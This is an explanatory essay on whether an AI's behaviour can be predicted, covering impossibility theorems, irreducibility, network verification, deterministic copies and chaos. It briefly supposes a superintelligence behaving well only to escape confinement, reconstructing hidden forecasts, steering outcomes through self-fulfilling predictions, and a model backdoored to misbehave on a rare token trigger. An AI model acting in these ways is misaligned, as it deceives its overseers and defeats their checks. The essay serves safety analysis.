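in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

Someone can set the device up so that it is guaranteed to answer "Will it rain?" correctly, and can do the same for every other kind of weather.

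For every device, there is some Γ that it cannot infer. To prove this, let Γ be the device's own conclusion. One of the questions is then "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" If the device answers "yes", the correct answer is "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", the correct answer is "yes", so it is also wrong.

This proof uses no laws of physics. It assumes only that the device's answer is part of the history in question and that the answer must be guaranteed correct. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a later, simpler presentation of the theorem. That version holds even for finite universes without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices that can solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. It also holds if the programmers give the device the correct answer in advance, because the device still has to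 state it.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work, and could calculate the whole future. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, though only "in a limited sense". For any particular fact, some possible device can infer it, and Wolpert grants that the questions a device can't answer correctly are often of no interest. An engineer who wants to know whether an AI will open the floodgates doesn't need to care that her computer can't answer a trick question about its own answer. But adding more devices doesn't remove the limit, because a group of devices that pool their answers is itself a device.

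Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if they are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. The setups of two such devices, Alice and Bob, form a grid in which Alice's setup picks the row, Bob's picks the column, and each square contains both their answers. To infer Bob's answer, Alice needs one row in which her answer always matches his, so that she can correctly answer "Is Bob's answer 'yes'?", and another in which her answer always differs from his, for "Is Bob's answer 'no'?" Bob needs two columns of the same kinds. But Alice's matching row crosses Bob's differing column, and in that square their answers would have to both match and differ.

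A device has a stronger power, which Wolpert calls strong inference, if it can put another device into any setup and still infer what that device will conclude. No two devices, including two superintelligences, can have this power over each other, whether or not they are independent. One device can have it over another, though, so the theorem leaves open that a superintelligence might have it over people.

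### Sequences that defeat a predictor

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) works out how complicated a system must be to defeat a given predictor, when the predictor is a program that reads a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. Legg allowed these programs unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first.

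Suppose a predictor always predicts that the next bit in a sequence will be whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can defeat it by always making the next bit the opposite of its prediction. At the start there is a tie, so it predicts 0 and we write 1. Now 1 is more common, so it predicts 1 and we write 0. This restores the tie, so the pattern repeats as 101010... and the predictor is wrong every time.

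A slightly better predictor looks at the latest bit, finds the last time that bit occurred before, and predicts whatever followed it then. If the bit has not occurred before, it predicts 0. This predictor learns 101010… after two mistakes, but the same method produces a new sequence that defeats it:

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
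| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 |
| 11011 | 1 | 0 |
| 110110 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101100 | 0 | 1 |

After the first three bits, the sequence repeats 1100 forever. A person would soon notice the pattern, but this predictor gets every bit wrong.

The method works on every computable predictor. A program can generate the defeating sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions to run it and reverse its output, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a fixed amount above the predictor's. Guessing randomly doesn't help the predictor much. For each bit, a program can estimate whether the predictor is more likely to guess 0 or 1 and choose the less likely value, which leaves the predictor doing no better than a coin toss.

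A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be simple enough to be one of those it was supposed to learn.

Legg also showed that a complexity of about n is enough. His predictor runs every program of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs eventually stop printing bits, and the predictor can't tell in general which ones will. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that print forever. When that many programs have printed enough bits, the predictor stops waiting for the rest. For n = 1,000, this number takes about 1,021 bits to write down, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

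A predictor can be simpler than the particular sequence it learns to predict. Suppose a sequence begins with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever. Its complexity is almost certainly about a million bits, but a predictor that always predicts 0 will make roughly half a million mistakes and none after that. Similarly, a simple program can learn any sequence that repeats the same block, however complex the block is.

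### Sequences that need a complex predictor

The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are very slow to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. This predictor tries all programs of up to n bits and runs each for 2^(n+1) steps. A program that generates a sequence this predictor can't learn must sometimes take more than 2^n steps to produce the nth bit, because it has to run the predictor first.

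Lewis and Richardson's contest over computing time applies here too, because an agent that defies a predictor by simulating it has to do all the predictor's computation and a little more. In this case neither could finish in practice, since by the hundredth bit the predictor may need about 6 × 10^60 steps.

Legg's theorem does not imply that a predictor of an isolated AI running at any ordinary speed must be complex. Some program computes the AI's outputs quickly, so the short predictor would eventually learn them. But it might make an astronomical number of mistakes first, and it would need too much computing time to run in practice.

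Legg's last theorem limits what anyone can prove about strong predictors. For any suitable formal system F, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, F cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Legg estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of F.

The proof resembles Chaitin's. If F could prove that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, a search program of perhaps 10,000 bits could find that proof and print the predictor. But a predictor that strong needs about a million bits, so F contains no such proof, provided that F proves no false statements of this kind.

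Legg infers that research on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, and so must research on agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. This is reasonable, but the theorem concerns only one very strong guarantee, that a predictor will succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity. Weaker guarantees may be easy to prove. For example, Legg proved that the short predictor learns every sequence that can be computed fast enough, which includes anything a real machine could print.

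### What an agent needs in order to defy a prediction

To defy a prediction, an agent must first learn what it is, either by reading it or by calculating it. She then needs enough time and freedom to do something else, and a reason to do it. If any of these is missing, she will not deliberately prove the prediction wrong.

An AI often has no reason to defy a prediction. If a spectator had announced Deep Blue's winning move, the program would have lost the game by avoiding it. A superintelligence that wanted to be released from confinement might willingly fulfill a prediction that it would behave well. It would have a reason to be unpredictable when somebody could use the prediction against it, as in poker or war. It could then also choose at random. Lewis and Richardson set this tactic aside because it makes an agent only as unpredictable as its source of randomness and doesn't require knowing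 the prediction.

An agent also can't defy a prediction that it never discovers. An engineer can run her forecast on a separate computer and hide the result until the AI has acted. A superintelligence might still reconstruct the forecast if it knew her methods and data and had more computing power than she did. She can make this harder by keeping some of her data secret.

An agent may be unable to falsify every part of a published prediction if the prediction also describes how the agent will react to it. Suppose the predictor announces "red" and adds that the box will flash green if it reads "red". The box cannot make both statements false, because flashing red makes the announcement correct and flashing green makes the description of its reaction correct.

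### Published forecasts that come true

People who react to a forecast don't usually do the exact opposite of what it says. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon showed for elections, that a forecaster can often allow for the public's reaction and still publish a correct forecast.

Suppose private polling suggests that a candidate will win 60 per cent of the vote. If a newspaper publishes a forecast, some of her supporters become complacent and stay at home. Let p be the published forecast and v her actual share, both in per cent, and suppose that

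v = 66 − 0.2p.

If the newspaper publishes 60, she gets 66 − 12 = 54 per cent, and the forecast is wrong. If it then publishes 54, she gets 55.2 per cent. But if it publishes 55, she gets 66 − 11 = 55 per cent, as forecast. So 55 is a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it.

If v changes continuously with p, there is always a fixed point. Since v is also between 0 and 100, the difference v − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 100, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

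There may be no fixed point if the result jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose the candidate gets 45 per cent whenever the forecast is above 50, and 55 per cent otherwise. Every published forecast is then wrong, just as every prediction is wrong for Ismael's box. The forecaster also has to know how people will react to the forecast, which is often harder than measuring how they would vote without one.

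Rummens and Cuypers write such cases as P = f(P), where f describes how the action depends on the prediction. Many of these equations have solutions, although Rummens and Cuypers think that solutions are exceptional. An agent with two possible actions can react in only four ways: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the prediction says, or do the opposite. Only doing the opposite makes every prediction wrong. With ten possible actions, about 65 per cent of all the possible ways of reacting leave at least one prediction that would come true. But real agents don't choose their reactions at random, and one that wants to defy predictions will pick a way of reacting that makes every prediction wrong.

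### Agents that predict each other's probabilities

Random choices can restore a fixed point even for defiant agents. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether the probability that a program will print 1 is above some number, such as 50 per cent. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is higher and "no" if it is lower. If the probability equals the number, the oracle may answer at random.

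A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 50 per cent, then print 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle were more likely to return "yes", the program would probably print 0, so the oracle should have returned "no" every time. If it were more likely to return "no", the program would probably print 1, so it should have returned "yes" every time. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it returns each answer half the time. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly 50 per cent, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

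Two agents can use the oracle to predict each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each put down a coin. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle which side the other is more likely to choose. If Bob were more likely to choose heads, Alice would always choose heads, and Bob would then always choose tails, which is a contradiction. The same goes for tails, so both must choose heads half the time. Each can know the other's probabilities exactly but can't predict the other's choice on a particular turn.

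No ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could, an agent could use it to calculate the probability that the oracle would answer "yes" to a question about the agent's own next action. The agent could then choose the less likely result without randomising, and the oracle would be wrong. Mutual prediction works here because the agents receive the oracle's answers but cannot calculate the probabilities behind them.

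### When the superintelligence is the predictor

These limits also apply to a superintelligence that tries to predict people. If it had to reveal its prediction first, a stubborn person choosing between tea and coffee could prove it wrong by picking the other drink. A box with two lights could do the same if it were built to turn on the light that wasn't predicted, so defying a prediction in this way takes very little intelligence.

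A superintelligence could keep its predictions to itself, and a person who isn't told the prediction would find it much harder to do the opposite. Legg's theorem guarantees that for any computable superintelligence, there is a sequence it would fail to predict, but the method for generating that sequence requires a copy of the superintelligence and enough computing power to run it.

It could also publish predictions and choose among those that would come true. Ismael points out that when a question has several self-fulfilling answers, a predictor can give whichever one has the effects it prefers. For example, if a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a forecaster could have a perfect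 record and still have influenced what happened.

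## How much computation does a correct prediction take?

An engineer usually wants to know whether an AI will do something in the next hour or year, rather than whether it will ever do it. She could find out by running the program for that long, but the answer would come too late to be a warning, so she needs to know whether there is a quicker way.

### Questions with a time limit

The bounded halting problem asks whether a program p stops on an input x within t steps. Suppose someone claims to have a quick method, `stops_within(p, x, t)`, that is right about every program and takes far fewer than t steps. A variation on `opposite`, the program from the proof of the halting problem, defeats it:

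```
contrary(p, t):
    if stops_within(p, (p, t), t) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text with t set to one million, it loops forever if the quick method returns "yes", so the method is wrong. If the method returns "no" after 1,000 steps, `contrary` stops long before the millionth step, so the method is wrong again. The method can be right only if it takes nearly a million steps to return "no", which leaves `contrary` too few steps to stop before the limit. Any method that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long as the program it is predicting.

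The time hierarchy theorem shows that programs can solve more problems when they have more time. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a version for Turing machines with two tapes. For inputs of n symbols, some problems can be solved in about n² × (log n)² steps but not in about n² steps. If n is a million, these limits are roughly 4 × 10^14 and 10^12 steps, ignoring constant factors. Zwirn and Delahaye infer that nobody can speed up a universal machine by much more than a factor of (log n)², because a faster universal machine would also speed up every program it runs, including programs for problems that the theorem shows need the time.

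These results don't rule out faster prediction on better hardware. An engineer whose computer is a thousand times faster than the AI's could predict an hour of the AI's behaviour in under four seconds by running a copy of it, if she had all its inputs. The number of steps also depends on the machine's design. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs only about n. But extra tapes can at best reduce the number of steps to roughly its square root.

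Like Turing's theorem, this theorem concerns methods that have to work for every program, so a particular program that somebody wants to predict may still have an enormous shortcut.

### Shortcuts in a row of cells

Elementary cellular automata are among the simplest programs for studying shortcuts. Each one is a row of black and white cells. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

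Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If the first row has a single black cell, working out the next n rows takes about n² updates, because the pattern gets wider at every step. But whenever n is a power of two, the row after n steps has only two black cells, n cells to the left and right of the start. We therefore know what the row looks like after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps without making about a trillion updates. Rule 158 is also easy to predict, since its rows alternate between two repeating patterns.

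Zwirn and Delahaye found no such shortcut for rule 30, whose pattern looks random, or for rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can act as a universal machine if someone encodes a program in the starting row.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to work through all the steps before it. He conjectured that most complex processes are like this. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that this definition is fragile. Suppose a program simulates rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swaps them back in the final row. It never computes any of the actual earlier rows, but it isn't a shortcut, because it does just as much work.

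Zwirn and Delahaye proposed a formal definition that allows for such near-copies. In 2011 they allowed too little time even to write out a row of cells, a problem that Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, corrected. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, and let T(n) be the time that the fastest possible program takes to compute it. A program follows nearly the same path as the process if, on its way to f(n), it produces data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, and

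some fixed program can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in at most about T(i)/i steps.

The process is strongly irreducible if every program that computes f follows nearly the same path for every n. Zwirn proved that no program can then be faster than the best program that computes f(1), f(2) and so on in turn, except by a constant factor. A weaker version of irreducibility requires programs to follow nearly the same path only for infinitely many values of n.

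The theorem is conditional, and neither paper proves that any particular process is irreducible. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the powers of two, the factorials and the prime numbers. At least three of these are poor candidates. To calculate 2^100, we can repeatedly square and double, which takes us through 2^3, 2^6, 2^12, 2^25 and 2^50 and skips nearly all the other powers. Zwirn observed in 2013 that powers of three have a similar shortcut, and that we can multiply the numbers in a factorial in any order. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a large number without finding them all.

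Zwirn then suggested two other candidates. One takes the first n starting patterns in a list for Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, and counts how many are still alive after n steps. This seems to require running every pattern, but Zwirn writes that "a rigorous proof remains to be found". The earlier candidates show that when a process seems to have no shortcut, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

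Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them is much slower than some other program that does. Zwirn has to exclude these problems from his definition, though he notes that Blum constructed them for the proof and that experts doubt any natural problem is like this.

Experts have also disagreed about what counts as proof. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call rule 110 the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible, because it is universal. Zwirn and Delahaye later listed it only as a candidate. Rule 110's universality means that the time hierarchy theorem limits how fast any method that works for every starting row can be. But Zwirn and Delahaye considered only the row with a single black cell, and rule 110 might have a shortcut from there.

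### Is any AI irreducible?

Yampolskiy, arguing that AI is unpredictable, lists irreducibility next to Rice's theorem as a well-established impossibility result. He says it shows that nobody can predict a program's complex behaviour without running it. But Wolfram's general claim is a conjecture, and Yampolskiy gives no proof that it holds for any AI. He also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed we can't ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. Turing's theorem doesn't show this, and the proofs that millions of five-state machines never stop are counterexamples.

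Wolfram is more cautious about minds, writing in his 2002 book only that he suspects the computations behind human thought are often irreducible.

Zwirn's definition of irreducibility doesn't apply to a single answer from a language model because, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program for a single result is one that prints it. It also doesn't apply to a fixed network that accepts inputs of limited length, because a huge table could store all its outputs. An agent that runs for more and more steps could be irreducible in Zwirn's sense. Proving this would require ruling out every shortcut through billions of weights, and Zwirn and Delahaye could not do that even for a rule with eight entries.

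Even if an agent were irreducible, that would only mean that predicting its complete state takes a lot of computation. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent will open the floodgates may not need to predict its complete state.

### Predicting the large scale without the details

Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether something similar works for elementary cellular automata, including ones that appear irreducible. Their method, coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single summary cell. The summaries are useful if they follow a rule of their own, because we can then predict later summaries from earlier ones and ignore the original cells.

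To find out whether a summary works, they ran the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks. Let A be the original rule and P the function that summarises a block. They looked for a new rule B such that, for all blocks x, y and z,

P(A run for N steps on x, y, z) = B(P(x), P(y), P(z)).

The left-hand side is the summary of the middle block after N steps. If two sets of blocks have the same summaries at the start but different summaries N steps later, no such rule B exists, and they had to try another P or N.

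This works for rule 146, which makes a cell black if it and both its neighbours were black in the row before, or if one neighbour was the only black cell of the three. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarised each block of three cells as a single cell, which they made black only when all three were black. These summaries follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the row before.

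Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row on the previous step, since every other combination produces at least one white cell among the three. Large black areas therefore lose one cell at each end at every step, and new ones never form. If a row contains a stretch of exactly 1,001 black cells, three will be left after 499 steps, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

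This prediction is exact even though rule 146 is very sensitive to details. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small part of the starting row without changing its summary, the differences spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the later summaries stayed the same. A small change can therefore have large effects on a system's details without affecting the feature someone wants to predict.

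Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They didn't know whether these rules resist coarse-graining for some deep reason or whether they had too little computing power to find a way.

The figure of 240 overstates the method's power because some of the successes are nearly worthless. One summary of rule 110 records only whether a block of five cells is white, black, white, black, white. The rule never produces this pattern, so the summary correctly predicts that it will be absent after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this is trivial. Another summary of rule 110 uses blocks of six cells and merges only two of the 64 possible blocks, so it discards almost no information.

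They found a better example in a universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, in which each cell has 14 possible states. The design leaves some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in so that the cell keeps its state. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they report that a four-state summary then captures three kinds of structure that never change. Although the automaton can carry out any computation, anyone can predict these structures indefinitely by copying them from one row to the next.

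In the same paper, they argue that almost all cellular automata can be coarse-grained with large enough blocks. They base this on experiments with thousands of random rules, not on a proof. Much of the evidence concerns whether some pattern never appears, which is the trivial kind of success they had with rule 110. They also use "undecidable" and "irreducible" interchangeably, which is misleading because the state after any fixed number of steps is decidable.

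Finding a good summary can take far more computation than using it. Blocks of N cells have 2^(2^N) possible two-colour summaries, which is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. Testing every summary for blocks of seven would take about 10^28 years at a thousand a second. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided testing every summary by abandoning a partly specified one as soon as it led to a contradiction. They searched every pair of elementary rules on an ordinary laptop and found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells, but none with blocks of seven.

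Yampolskiy cites the 2004 paper as a practical demonstration of predictability, and it does show that a process can be hard to predict in detail but easy to predict in some other respect. But Israeli and Goldenfeld could not freely choose what to predict, because each rule allows only certain summaries. An engineer needs a summary of an AI's behavior that includes whether it harms anyone, and the paper's results are no reason to expect that such a summary exists.

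### Checking a neural network for every input

Predicting what a neural network will do with one known input takes little computation, but checking what it will do with every possible input is much harder. Gumbau Mezquita describes the general problem of checking a fixed finite system as decidable but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that some of these problems take an impractical amount of time, but this is unproven, unlike the time hierarchy theorem.

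Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each one multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and returns the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't. If we know which units return zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check over a range of inputs. But in a network with m units, there can be up to 2^m combinations of units that return zero and units that don't.

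In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network produce an output in a given range. We can quickly check a proposed input by running the network. But a method that always found such an input quickly, or showed that there was none, could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

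The reason is that ReLUs can represent logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and a puzzle requires at least one of them to be 1. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if it isn't. To require that a is 0 instead, we replace a with 1 − a. A network can add up these expressions for a thousand requirements, and its output will reach 1,000 only if some choice of inputs satisfies them all. Anyone who could quickly check whether the output ever reaches 1,000 could quickly solve the puzzle. (The inputs to a network can also be fractions, but a few extra units can detect and exclude those.)

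This is also a worst-case result, and a network trained to do a job may be much easier to check than one built from a logic puzzle. Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Such a network has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units, but the method could rule out huge numbers of them at once.

A language model makes this far harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Yet if each step of an argument ruled out half of the remaining inputs, about 16,610 steps would be enough. A proof may therefore still be possible, but it would have to deal with large groups of inputs together.

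One way to do this with little computation is to calculate a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. If the calculated range of the final output is safe, the real output must be safe too, so this is a sound verifier. But the ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two units both return x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the range calculated from the two units' ranges is −1 to 1. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, and a frontier language model has many layers and billions of weights, so the final range may be too wide to show that the model is safe even if it is.

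### Estimating behaviour from the weights

An engineer who can't prove that a network will behave well may settle for estimating the probability that it will misbehave. She can run it on random inputs and count the failures, but this works poorly when failures are rare. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, she will probably see nothing wrong in a million tests. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center is looking for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights with less computation than sampling needs.

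A single unit shows how this could work. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and every weight is 0.01. If the inputs are independent, their weighted total has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.

The total also follows a bell curve very closely, so we can calculate that it will exceed 6 about once in a billion times. The calculation takes one pass through the weights, while measuring the same probability by sampling would take billions of runs.

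The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the inputs are independent. If all 10,000 inputs are copies of a single coin flip, the total is either 100 or −100, and it exceeds 6 half the time. The weights of this unit are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the layers before it. A good estimator therefore has to track how units vary together. Doing this for every pair of 10,000 units requires about 50 million numbers, which is manageable. But relationships among three or more units quickly become too numerous to record, so the estimator has to find the ones that matter.

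Some behaviour is too rare to noticeably affect an average. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular sequence of ten tokens. The chance that this sequence appears in a random input of 1,000 tokens is about 1 in 10^47. An estimate of how often the model misbehaves on random inputs could therefore be accurate to forty decimal places and still miss this behaviour. Yet a person who knows the sequence can trigger it on the first attempt.

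## Could we run a copy of the system and watch it?

An engineer who can't work out from an AI's weights what it will do can run a copy of it. If two identical computers run the same code on the same inputs with the same random seed, they go through the same steps, so the copy's behaviour exactly predicts the original's. No theorem rules this out, since the results of Turing and Rice don't limit what anyone can learn by running one program for a fixed number of steps. Copying works even for a computationally irreducible process, because the copy runs every step instead of taking a shortcut.

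Suppose the AI operates the floodgates of a dam. If the engineer has no faster computer, she can run the copy first and keep the original switched off until the copy has finished. She can hide the result from the original so that it can't deliberately act against the prediction. She can also return the copy to any saved moment, change one email and see what it does next, which nobody can do with a human employee.

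### A computer that simulates its own world

The AI at the dam will act in a world that contains the engineer's computer, so a complete simulation of that world would have to include the simulation itself. The simulated computer would also be running a simulation, and so on, which seems to require infinite computation. But *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a computer can simulate a universe that contains it.

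The proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem. Let f be any computable function of data x and a program's text. Kleene proved that there is a program n* that returns f(x, n*) for every x. So programmers can write a program as if it already had a copy of its own text. A simple example is a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file.

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and an environment. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at time t if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. He assumes that time passes in discrete steps, that the laws are deterministic, and that some program can compute g. The computer must also be universal, with memory that can grow as needed, and it must be able to receive data from its environment. For any fixed t, the recursion theorem then gives a program n* such that, for every w,

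output of n* on w = g(t, w, n*).

If someone gives the computer the complete starting state of everything outside it, the computer can therefore work out the state of the entire universe at time t, including its own. Wolpert does not assume that our universe meets these conditions.

The computer can't finish calculating the state of the universe at time t until after t, so its answer comes too late to be a forecast. If it finished by t, its memory at t would have to contain a full description of the universe, including that same memory and everything else. The description would be too long to fit. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer stores the starting state, counts up to t, and only then calculates the environment's state at t. Its own state at t is easy to work out because it was only counting. Wolpert calls this a mild kind of "cheating", but it satisfies the theorem.

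This delay affects only a computer that simulates itself along with everything else. The engineer can still run a copy of the AI faster than the original if she has the AI's inputs and they don't depend on what her computer does.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

In practice, a language model can give different responses to the same prompt even when it makes no random choices. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment with Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable token. They got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens,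 New York" and eight said "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A model's response can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The numerical differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

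Thinking Machines Lab found that a server returns exactly the same results when it receives exactly the same batch twice, so the variation was not caused by parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. The researchers rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version that has an average slowdown of about 34 per cent and lets users set a random seed for each request.

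An engineer who controls the server can therefore remove numerical nondeterminism if she accepts the engineering trade-offs. An agent's behavior can also vary with other things, such as the time on the clock and the order in which its tools respond. If she records all of these and gives the recording to the copy, the copy will repeat what the AI did. She can't do the same for the AI's future behavior, because the events she would need to record haven't happened yet.

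### Inputs from a chaotic world

To predict what the AI at the dam will do tomorrow, the copy needs tomorrow's water levels, weather reports and emails. Without them, the engineer gets only conditional predictions, for example, that the AI will open the floodgates if the water rises above ten metres. If every exchange with the outside world had three possible outcomes, she would need predictions for 59,049 possible histories after ten exchanges and about 3.5 billion after twenty. She could try to simulate the outside world as well, but she would then need a model of everyone who might write to the AI, and what they write may depend on what the AI does.

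Some inputs are hard to forecast because they come from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula. If a forecaster's initial error is ε, the error after time t is roughly

C × ε × e^(λt),

where C is a constant and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches δ, it lasts for a time

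T = (1/λ) × ln(δ / Cε).

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision divides ε by ten, which adds only ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with an object whose position x, in metres, changes once a second according to the rule

new x = x² − 1.9.

The object starts at 0.5, and the forecaster's measurement is wrong by a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. Her forecast lasts 49 seconds. If she measures a million times more precisely, it lasts 74 seconds, so each tenfold improvement adds only about four seconds. The paper treats the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, as the limit of any possible measurement. Even if her error were that small, her forecast would last only about three times as long as the first.

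The same formula applies to a superintelligence. It might build better instruments or find a better model of the weather, but more precise measurements would extend its forecasts only slowly. The paper cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can calculate, for every chaotic system, how far ahead it can predict. The argument is only a sketch, and even if it is correct, someone could still find the limit for one particular system by experiment, as in the example above.

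Some facts about a chaotic system are also easy to predict. If the object's position x is between −1.9 and 1.9, then x² is between 0 and 3.61, so its next position, x² − 1.9, is between −1.9 and 1.71. The object will therefore stay in that range forever, and we can know this from a rough measurement of its starting point. Similarly, the engineer needs to know next month's weather only if the AI's decision to open the floodgates depends on it.

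### Small errors in an imperfect copy

Someone who doesn't have the AI's weights might train another model to imitate it. Suppose the imitation predicts each of the AI's steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 1,000 steps of a long task right is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent. The chance falls below one half after 69 steps. To have an even chance of predicting the whole task, the imitation would need to be right about 99.93 per cent of the time at each step.

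The responses about Feynman diverged in a similar way, even though they all came from the same model. After 1,000 tokens, the most common response accounted for 7.8 per cent of the runs. We would expect that share if about 99.7 per cent of the matching runs continued to match at each new token.

These figures are for predicting every step exactly, and many errors at that level don't matter. The imitation might get the wording of an email wrong but correctly predict that the AI will send it. An agent that checks its work may also reach the same result through different steps. The chance of correctly predicting whether the floodgates will open could therefore be far higher than 0.004 per cent. But a single error can also ruin the forecast, for example if the imitation predicts the wrong command and everything afterwards depends on that command.

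### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

Since the engineer doesn't know the AI's future inputs, she might run the copy on a random sample of typical ones and count the failures. Suppose she sees none in 3,000 runs. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3000,

which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. If the failure rate were any higher than that, she would have seen at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 0.1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. A good approximation for this bound is three divided by the number of runs, as long as none of them failed.

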